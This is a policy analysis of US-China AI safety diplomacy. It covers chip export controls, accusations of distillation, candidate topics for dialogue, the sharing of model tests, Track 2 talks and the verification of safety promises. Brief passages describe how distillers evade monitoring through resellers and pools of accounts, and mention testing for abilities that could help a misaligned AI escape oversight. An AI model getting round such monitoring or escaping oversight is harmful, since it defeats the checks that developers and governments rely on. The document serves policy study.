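Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing caused much of the delay. China's economic planning agency approves each purchase separately, and by August it had let ByteDance and Tencent import roughly 10,000 chips each, according to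 Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's family to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, and attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, as The Straits Times reported. He is probably right about the government, but Chinese companies seem to want many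 more chips than they can get. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000.

Chinese companies can't easily get around the chip export controls through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needs a license wherever it is located, according to the legal briefing *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But for several years Chinese companies rented computing power from data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighboring countries, apparently within the law.

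The November rule targets this practice. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. American AI companies train their models on more than 100,000. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips to run experiments without its supplier needing a license, but far too few to train a frontier model.

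The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, unless the customer is American. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the department will judge applications case by case and has exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. The department is taking public comments until 19 January, so parts of the rule may change.

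### Why Beijing treats the controls as a test

Both Chinese ministries that responded to the November rule accused Washington of going back on what the two presidents had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. In the remarks that state media quoted, neither ministry cited a specific promise about chips. The AI commitments that both governments published in September don't contain one, and the US Trade Representative said that chip controls had not come up at the May summit, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The ministries presumably meant that new restrictions go against the general promise to stabilize relations.

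The way the controls work gives better grounds for the suspicion. The January conditions cover the supply of chips, the buyer's customers and the hardware, but not how the buyer tests its models. The November rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese laboratory could adopt every safety practice that Americans recommend and still not be allowed to buy a Blackwell chip. If Washington mainly feared unsafe models, one would expect a careful Chinese developer to find it easier to get chips than a careless one.

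An American official could coherently reply that the controls are meant to limit China's military power and preserve the American lead, and that safety is a separate policy. But Bessent linked that lead to safety on 20 November, when he said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The November rule also gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt American assurances in general. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In the department's view, companies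 that followed its old advice were therefore breaking the law.

Still, the controls are a poor test of whether Washington is sincere about safety. Domestic politics probably influenced the November rule at least as much as the talks did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned the week before over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, said this controversy drove the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong also blamed domestic pressure, along with "departmental power struggles".

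Beijing also has export controls of its own. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its control list, many of them in AI, and required exporters to start registering such deals immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A month later, Washington formally repealed an unenforced Biden-era control on the export of model weights. (It still uses individual orders. In June it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in July it was still limiting the more capable one, Mythos 5, to approved American users.)

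### Four ways to handle chips

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants to tighten them. He thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", the news site Domino Theory reported in May. With a large lead, Washington could take its time deciding which AI rules it wants and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic argued in its policy memo that month that a long lead would also make it easier to work with Chinese experts on safety.

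McGuire wants the larger lead to produce agreements that would limit China's AI development to some extent, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep chips off the agenda, but they don't think the dialogue should be a negotiation at all. They want specialists to compare how they test models and reduce specific risks, without either side making concessions. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, a condition that American advocates of separation often leave out. For example, it should not press China to give up open-source releases, particularly since Washington encourages them at home.

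Singer also rejects any deal in which the United States eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, though he says little about why. Sheehan (2026) gives a reason in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He argues that safety is a hard and constantly changing problem, and that people who work on it only as a concession to another country will do it badly. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and learns what it can from the other. He would have the United States walk away from talks if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips.

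Sheehan's argument is persuasive for research, since concessions cannot create another country's interest in a subject. It is weaker for simple, visible acts. A government could keep a promise to report a serious AI accident within a day, or to hold back one dangerous model, without caring much about safety. Governments have traded commitments like these for other things in arms control, and such commitments can be useful even when a government agrees to them reluctantly.

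Xiao asks for less. She wants both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, though existing controls could stay. She thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. Her request may be harder to meet than it sounds, because Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. If officials could not impose new controls in the weeks before each meeting, Beijing could postpone most of them by agreeing to more meetings.

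Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations is the most willing to trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression", notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. But China has little reason to make concessions for looser controls if they hardly matter. If DeepSeek is as short of chips as the leaked transcript suggests, looser controls would be valuable to China, but Washington would be giving up more than Mallaby implies. The trade would also be riskier for the United States, because China could break its promise after receiving chips that the United States could not take back. Offering rented computing power instead would reduce that risk, since a data center can cut off a customer.

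The consultant Paul Triolo objects mainly to the first position. He pointed out that Anthropic's memo never explained how deeper safety engagement could survive "sharper competitive denial". He also wrote that publicly describing Chinese progress as the result of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical dialogue harder. His objection is partly about language, so Washington could address some of it by describing its controls differently while keeping them in place.

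| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten controls for leverage and time | China accepts a safety limit after a tightening; Americans spend the extra time on safety | China leaves the talks; Americans use the lead only to go faster |
| Keep chips and safety apart | Specialists keep exchanging useful information despite new restrictions | Either side makes chips a condition for taking part |
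| No new restrictions just before talks | Meetings fail, or become less technical, after a new restriction | Substantive meetings follow soon after new restrictions |
| Trade relief for a safety pact | China offers a specific commitment that others can check, in return for chips | China won't make such an offer, or refuses the chips |

The record so far slightly favors keeping the subjects separate. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side reportedly wanted relief from the export controls. In September 2026, Chinese officials came to New York without getting it and, days later, agreed to an incident channel. This counts against the view that Washington must make concessions on chips before China will talk. But Washington had permitted sales of H200 chips in January, and Mallaby could argue that this improved the atmosphere.

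There is less evidence for tightening controls. The American lead helped bring about the talks, because Mythos alarmed officials in both countries, but nobody has shown that chip controls helped. As far as is publicly known, China has not accepted any limit on its AI development in response to the controls. A lead gives more time for safety only if the American government is willing to use that time, and Trump does not want to slow down.

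No one has really tried Mallaby's trade either. When Washington allowed H200 sales, it asked for a 25% fee but no safety commitment. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that offering more H200s would win very few concessions, but offering Blackwell chips or rented computing power might win more.

The evidence on Xiao's advice is mixed. Twelve days before the New York meeting, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, but the meeting went ahead. The Shenzhen summit also went ahead, three days after the November rule. The more technical round of talks planned for late November would be a better test, since Xiao and Triolo worry most about that kind of exchange, but neither government has said whether it took place. If China canceled it because of the rule, their argument would look much stronger.

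### How much do Chinese companies owe to distillation?

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. By their account, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The advisory imposed none of the sanctions that Bessent had suggested over the summer.

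China's commerce ministry replied the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that learn from Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue.

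The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to how the Chinese companies gained access and what they took. The ministry's comparison with American companies doesn't address that objection, because Chinese developers give their open models away, as the ministry itself points out. The ministry's better argument is that the American companies' terms of use are unfair because they exclude customers by geography. A Chinese developer has no legitimate way to buy what an American start-up can buy, although even the start-up isn't allowed to use it to build a competitor.

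Whether distillation was wrong doesn't settle how much it contributed to the Chinese models' abilities. The agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They list the American models and the skills that each company copied, but their summary doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. They also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two American models came out later in 2025, and R1 was released in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

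Billions of tokens is also a small amount of training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on nearly 15 trillion. But developers often use a stronger model's answers in the last stages of training, where a small number of good examples can make a model much better at reasoning or writing code. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, and British testers were already examining K3 in August, so the copied data presumably went into those last stages.

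Distillation can't replace chips, either. DeepSeek's founder wanted 200,000 of them, which he would hardly have done if copying were enough. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones closely. This is the best available guide to how much distillation helps, but it includes the benefit of adopting methods that Americans have already proved, so distillation alone must account for less. It probably saves Chinese developers some months and a lot of money, while their own engineering accounts for most of the rest of their progress.

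Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). He was at least right that copying works better for keeping up than for overtaking. But if he believes China can never get ahead, distillation is a weaker reason for sanctions than his officials suggest.

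### The same monitoring can protect or exclude

The dispute matters for safety talks because the agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with other companies and cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Signs of distillation include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. The agencies also want companies to verify customers' identities more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

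A company would need most of the same tools to stop a criminal gang from using its model to attack hospitals, because the gang would also hide its location and spread its requests across many accounts. Bessent wants the talks with China to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and it is hard to see how companies could do that without checking who their customers are and warning each other about suspicious ones.

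A discussion of "best practices" against misuse could quickly become awkward, and both governments would have reasons to keep it vague. Chinese officials might end up endorsing a system that American companies use to shut out Alibaba. American officials would worry that explaining how companies catch criminals would also teach Chinese developers how to avoid detection.

One safety argument against distillation is that a developer may copy a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. But the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged companies to act because distillation threatened to "close the gap" with American companies. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the monitoring is meant to protect America's lead.

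Altering answers could also interfere with safety research. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to test an American model for dangerous abilities would send it thousands of automated questions, which looks a lot like distillation. If the American company gave it worse answers without telling it, the laboratory would publish false results. Companies could avoid this by registering outside testers, but they would then have to decide which Chinese institutions to trust.

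Anthropic offered its Mythos model to about 150 organizations in 15 countries so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to the latest American models could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would keep the subject out of the talks because it is "politically radioactive" in Washington, a phrase they take from Triolo. The exclusion may well be justified, since Mythos could also help Chinese hackers, but it leaves Chinese hospitals and power stations with flaws that the model might have found.

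The two purposes can be partly separated. A company can check every customer's requests for signs of an attack or a biological weapon, whatever the customer's nationality. Looking for heavy users who may be Chinese competitors is a different search, even if the same team does both. The two governments could compare methods for the first and leave the second out of the talks. But Washington can easily choose the second approach, as it did in the November chip rule, which requires data centers to record who owns their customers and, apart from the exemption for recommender systems, mostly doesn't address what those customers do with the chips.

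## Which subjects offer the best chance of progress?

In 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and now a fellow at GovAI, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible subjects for US-China talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would lead to real progress, and value meant how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Seven of the thirteen were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were AI safety specialists or people involved in Track 2 talks.

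Four subjects did best on the two measures combined:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The first three items on the list overlap, since a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen would fall under all three. Kimmel says they score highly because experts can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

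Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would happen. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than 50% chance (presumably a score above the middle of the scale): nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

Kimmel's account of failed talks helps explain the officials' pessimism. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets with the "intent" of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent.

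The two subjects the officials preferred avoid some of these problems. On nuclear risk, the governments already have an agreed sentence to build on. On open-source software, both countries run much of the same code, so a published repair helps both and neither has to give anything up. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with open-source software, but he warns that the work would need close cooperation. This is a serious obstacle, because anyone who finds a flaw has also found a way to attack, and each side would suspect the other of keeping its best discoveries. Open-source software also missed the top four overall, so either the panel considered it less important or the Track 2 group did not share the officials' confidence.

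The poll is too small to support firm conclusions. In a group of seven, one person changing a score by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Most of the thirteen respondents were Kimmel's contacts, and the rest came through referrals. There was no group of Chinese officials, so the feasibility scores depend largely on outsiders' guesses about what Beijing would accept. The poll also covered only twelve subjects, which Kimmel took partly from news coverage of the dialogue and partly from an earlier study.

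### Common ground on paper

For that study, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They looked for subjects on which the documents agreed, dropped any that seemed too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes, and suggested who should discuss the rest:

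- The governments should discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.
- Industry groups should bring in Chinese companies, or set up separate talks with them, particularly on ways to show where a piece of content came from.
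- Track 2 talks should take up new approaches to safety that governments have not yet settled on.

The method is more systematic than a poll of acquaintances, but it measures what governments and companies are willing to publish, and shared words such as "controllable" can hide different meanings. Even real agreement on paper doesn't show that officials could negotiate anything, which is what Kimmel asked his panel about. Both studies nevertheless point to dangerous capabilities and non-state actors, and this is mildly encouraging. (Only mildly, because Kimmel's list drew on the earlier one.)

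The United States and China have more in common on paper than they did in January 2025, mainly because TC260's latest framework covers self-improving models and models that deceive their testers. But they still differ over who should have access to AI laboratories. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an outside evaluator the continuing presence in the laboratory during development that Amodei proposes. The two governments would therefore find it easier to compare their methods than to adopt the same ones.

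### Xiao Qian's agenda

Xiao published her own agenda in the same month as Kimmel's poll. She took its three parts from the International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by Yoshua Bengio.

She considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. She also wants the two countries to cooperate against fraud and deepfakes, and to make their watermarks for AI-generated content compatible. Two of her suggestions go beyond non-state actors. She wants the governments to identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and to explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Criminals would ignore such lists, so if the lists restrained anyone, it would be the two governments' own hackers. This would make them more valuable than another promise about terrorists, but also much harder to agree on,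 as the 2015 experience suggests.

For malfunction, her second category, she wants a technical working group that meets regularly to compare how each country tests models, grades risks, reports incidents and decides when a model is ready for release.

The third is systemic effects, such as harm to children and the loss of jobs. Xiao thinks this may be the least sensitive area and the easiest one for showing goodwill. Her colleague Sun Chenghao makes similar suggestions in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and adds joint work on forecasting disasters and epidemics. They are probably right that these subjects are easy. But the United States doesn't need China's help to protect American children from chatbots, so success here would be little evidence that the two governments can handle a subject on which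 they depend on each other. It might still be useful to have something harmless to discuss when relations are bad.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals

The most detailed joint work on misuse comes from the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for what models may help users do in cyber, chemical and biological work, so that a terrorist refused by an American model could not turn to a Chinese one. He also proposes that they share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and set up emergency lines in case an attacker disguises an attack on one country as coming from the other.

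The guidelines would work best for closed models and do much less for the open-weight models that most leading Chinese developers release. MacCarthy and Schonander call securing these models an unsolved technical problem and suggest that the two countries work on it together. That seems more useful than arguing about whether China should release them.

Sharing information about suspects could also go wrong. An American company would hesitate to give Beijing the names of suspicious users because Chinese regulators count so much political content as a danger. Exchanging patterns of behavior without names would be safer.

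The replies to Chan's essay are cautious. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, points out that laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than nuclear plants, and that nobody has designed a working inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He likes Chan's ideas but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers use new technology against each other, and he ends by hoping that China and Taiwan will find a formula they can both accept. Progress on AI safety would take a long time if it depended on that.

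Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, sets three conditions for cooperation: it should deal with specific dangers and leave politics aside, proceed in small steps, and not hold back legitimate development. The last condition would rule out withholding capable models from poorer countries to fight terrorism. Another Chinese participant, Zheng Lefeng, doubts that two countries are enough, because criminals will look for the least regulated supplier anywhere. For now, most of the best models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between them would cover a large part of the problem, though less as other countries caught up.

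### Comparing the lists

Neither government has published a full agenda, so the table combines officials' remarks with experts' proposals. "State media" refers to the Yuyuan Tantian commentary on what China wanted from the November round.

| Subject | American list | Chinese list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Kimmel's panel; MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao | Yes |
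| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Chan; MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao | Yes for criminals, doubtful for governments |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Bessent; Chan | Xiao; state media | Yes; the presidents agreed on a channel in September |
| Malfunction and loss of control | Bessent; MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao; state media | Yes, without shared definitions |
| Testing models before release | Bessent; MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao | Partly; state media did not mention it |
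| Nuclear risk | Kimmel's panel | Xiao and colleagues | Yes |
| Repairing open-source software | Kimmel's former officials | Xiao, but only notices about flaws in AI | Partly |
| Deepfakes and the origin of content | Chan names the danger but proposes little | Xiao | Partly |
| Jobs, children and education | None | Xiao; Xiao and colleagues | No |
| A larger role for other countries | MacCarthy and Schonander, but only later | Zheng; state media | Partly |

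The lists overlap most on dangers from sources other than the two governments, such as terrorists, criminals or malfunctioning machines. They overlap less on anything that would require either government to change its own conduct.

### What testers can safely share

Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods. How much they could reveal depends on which part of a test they discuss.

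Testers first choose a dangerous ability to test for and decide what result would be alarming. They write tasks and a grading guide, then try to get the model's best possible performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails when asked casually may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts, and a determined criminal would try all of these.

Elicitation is one of the hardest parts of model testing to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that a technique for drawing out a model's best work in a test can also improve the model in ordinary use. It gives the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and was later built into some developers' products.

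The tasks can be sensitive too. Experts may need protected knowledge to write a realistic test of cyberattacks, and the finished test would reveal some of it. A developer who wanted the dangerous ability could also use the test to measure progress toward it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers might even use cyber evaluations to train the ability into a model. In joint testing, visitors with special access to a model or its computers could also tamper with them.

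The two sides could compare which abilities they test AI models for, which results worry them, and what a developer must do next. They could share ways to check whether a test is reliable, such as finding out whether its questions were in the model's training data, which would inflate the score. They could also run tests with the same software while keeping the dangerous questions to themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes such software, called Inspect. Tests for false or biased answers are even less sensitive.

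Bucknall and colleagues conclude that common protocols and research on verifying claims about AI are easier to share than tests. RAND also prefers less technical subjects, such as red lines and incident reporting. It notes that all three Chinese regulations on AI at the time required some form of incident reporting, so Americans could learn from China's experience.

*Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, is a little bolder. Its proposed topics include sharing technical details of tests for abilities that might help a misaligned AI escape oversight. The case for this exception is fairly strong, because a developer has little to gain from a model it can't supervise.

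Keeping elicitation techniques secret is also risky. If Chinese testers are worse at elicitation, they may declare a model safe when it isn't, and someone could then use that model against Americans. Such secrets also don't last long. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of them, but argues that a lead of even a few months might matter. The institute network has already published some general advice on elicitation, which Chinese testers can read. An American delegation could discuss that advice without revealing much, and withhold only its newest techniques.

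Exchanging results would be more lopsided than exchanging methods. Americans can download most of China's leading models and test them without asking Beijing, while Chinese testers can't do the same with a closed model such as Mythos. Beijing would therefore learn a lot from American results, while Washington would learn rather little from Chinese results unless they covered unreleased models.

### What Track 2 talks have contributed

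Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue is among the oldest. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that two private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of American president.

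Other groups have different aims. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists to issue public statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, ends with a text that both delegations accept. The latest is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

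The most useful product of these talks may be a set of glossaries. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams each wrote three reports on AI terms, which Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls "parallel glossaries". Negotiators can use them to spot words that the two governments use differently, such as *anquan*, though the glossaries don't remove those differences.

Brookings also counts the teams' emphasis on human control of nuclear decisions among the results. Biden and Xi agreed on that principle in 2024, and the unofficial talks may have helped them reach that agreement. But both presidents had their own reasons to want it, and Brookings is assessing its own project. The same doubt applies to the incident channel, although Chan and Xiao had both proposed something like it before Bessent did.

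The 2024 Geneva meeting is the best evidence of the limits of unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and blames poor diplomatic preparation. The unofficial talks had been running for more than four years by then. Some participants could have warned both delegations about the mismatch, but neither government had to consult them.

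David Edelman, Hass's guest and another former official, explains why governments use Track 2. Officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies, so they rely on outsiders to work out ideas that they can later adopt or disown. Many participants have worked in government and still know people there. This gives them real influence, but it is hard to trace because an official who adopts an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

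Track 1.5 meetings bring officials and experts together. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society hosted one in Beijing on 25 August 2026, where about 40 participants discussed cooperation on AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told the Global Times that these meetings can carry proposals to the departments that make decisions (*Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). Proposals can reach government more directly than from meetings of experts alone, but participants are presumably more careful about what they say with officials listening.

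Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that companies and universities know most about frontier models while governments have the power to act. She would start with named contacts for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade after the May summit. It could ask, for example, which safety measures would work less well without the other government.

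Both suggestions depend on experts being willing to take part. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to. She wants meetings online or in third countries, where researchers could speak frankly without worrying that attending would make later travel harder.

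## What would make a safety promise believable to the other side?

A simple game helps show which promises can work on reassurance alone and which need checking. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining a dangerous kind of AI work, such as letting models design their successors with little supervision, and racing ahead with it. The table uses invented numbers to show what a government gets from each outcome.

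| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing while the other side restrains at 2, mutual racing at 1, and restraining alone at 0. If it believes the other side will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is at least as good once p reaches 1/2, so reassurance can be enough. A government that puts the chance at 40% will race, but a few frank meetings that raise its estimate to 60% will lead it to restrain.

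Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4, because the winner would gain a decisive advantage over a rival that held back. The expected value of racing is then 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p expected from restraint, so racing is the better choice even for a government that is certain the other will keep its word.

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its promise, can change this. Suppose the other side catches cheating with probability q and then races too, so a cheat who is caught gets 1 instead of 4. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating when 3pq is at least 1. If p is 0.8, q must be at least about 0.42, so the checks could miss more than half of all cheating and still work. If p is below 1/3, no amount of checking is enough.

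That last result is too pessimistic because it includes only the effect of punishing cheats. Checking also protects the honest side, which can drop its own restraint once it catches the other racing. If it then gets 1 instead of 0, restraint is worthwhile when q is at least 1/(1 + 2p). Even a government that puts the chance of honesty at 20% could accept a deal whose checks caught about 72% of cheating.

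Which version of the game applies depends on the promise. A promise to let only humans decide to use nuclear weapons is like the first version, since a leader gains little by secretly giving that decision to a machine. A promise to limit the training of frontier models is probably closer to the second, at least for a president who says that "whoever wins AI wins".

The game treats each country as one player, although a government may sincerely promise something that its companies then fail to do. It ignores false alarms, which could end a deal that both sides were keeping. It also gives both sides the same payoffs, which *China is scared of AI* (Chan 2026) gives a reason to doubt. Chinese companies are short of computing power and believe that runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. If Beijing valued mutual restraint at 1.5 instead of 3, it would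 race even in the first game, however much it trusted Washington to hold back, because racing alone is worth 2.

The two governments may also disagree about whether trust or checking comes first. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western security practice treats trust as something that rules and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. Chinese officials could therefore refuse checks until there is trust, while American officials withhold trust until there are checks, and this could continue indefinitely. Xiao proposes that the governments stop aiming for strategic trust and try to make miscalculation less likely, for example by exchanging information about accidents. Such steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, do not limit what either side can build.

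### Lessons from three failures

Kimmel's three precedents, the unanswered call, the pledge on cyber theft and the suspended talks, went wrong in different ways.

In 2023, a call from the US defense secretary over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, went unanswered. When a line connects senior figures, either side can show anger by not answering. For AI incidents, it would be safer to have duty officers at each end with standing orders to acknowledge every message without asking their superiors. Either side could then stay silent only if someone countermanded those orders.

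The 2015 pledge on cyber theft failed partly because of its wording. As Kimmel quotes it, the pledge covered only theft that a government would "conduct or knowingly support" for a commercial purpose, so an accuser had to prove what the other government knew and wanted. An AI promise should describe something the other side can observe, such as sending a notice within a day of learning that an AI agent has entered a foreign network. The promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which only Wang Yi has announced, would have the same defect as the 2015 pledge.

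China suspended talks in 2022 in protest over Taiwan, and Kimmel adds that contacts also shrank after two earlier crises, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese jet. Suspending talks is an easy way to protest, but a warning about a runaway AI system matters most during a crisis. The two governments should therefore agree in writing that the incident channel stays open when the dialogue stops. The September texts at least list the two separately. But trade negotiators now run the dialogue, and if they also ran the channel, a tariff dispute could interrupt it as easily as a crisis over Taiwan.

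### What each side asks for

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has set out what might make such a proposal look less like one. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes her three principles:

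- Reciprocity. The two countries would exchange methods for testing models, reporting incidents and detecting deepfakes, but China would not fit itself into review or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone.
- Bounded scope. They would keep to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command. AI security should not become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
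- Openness. The arrangement should not turn into a closed club of technological powers, and developing countries should have a part in it.

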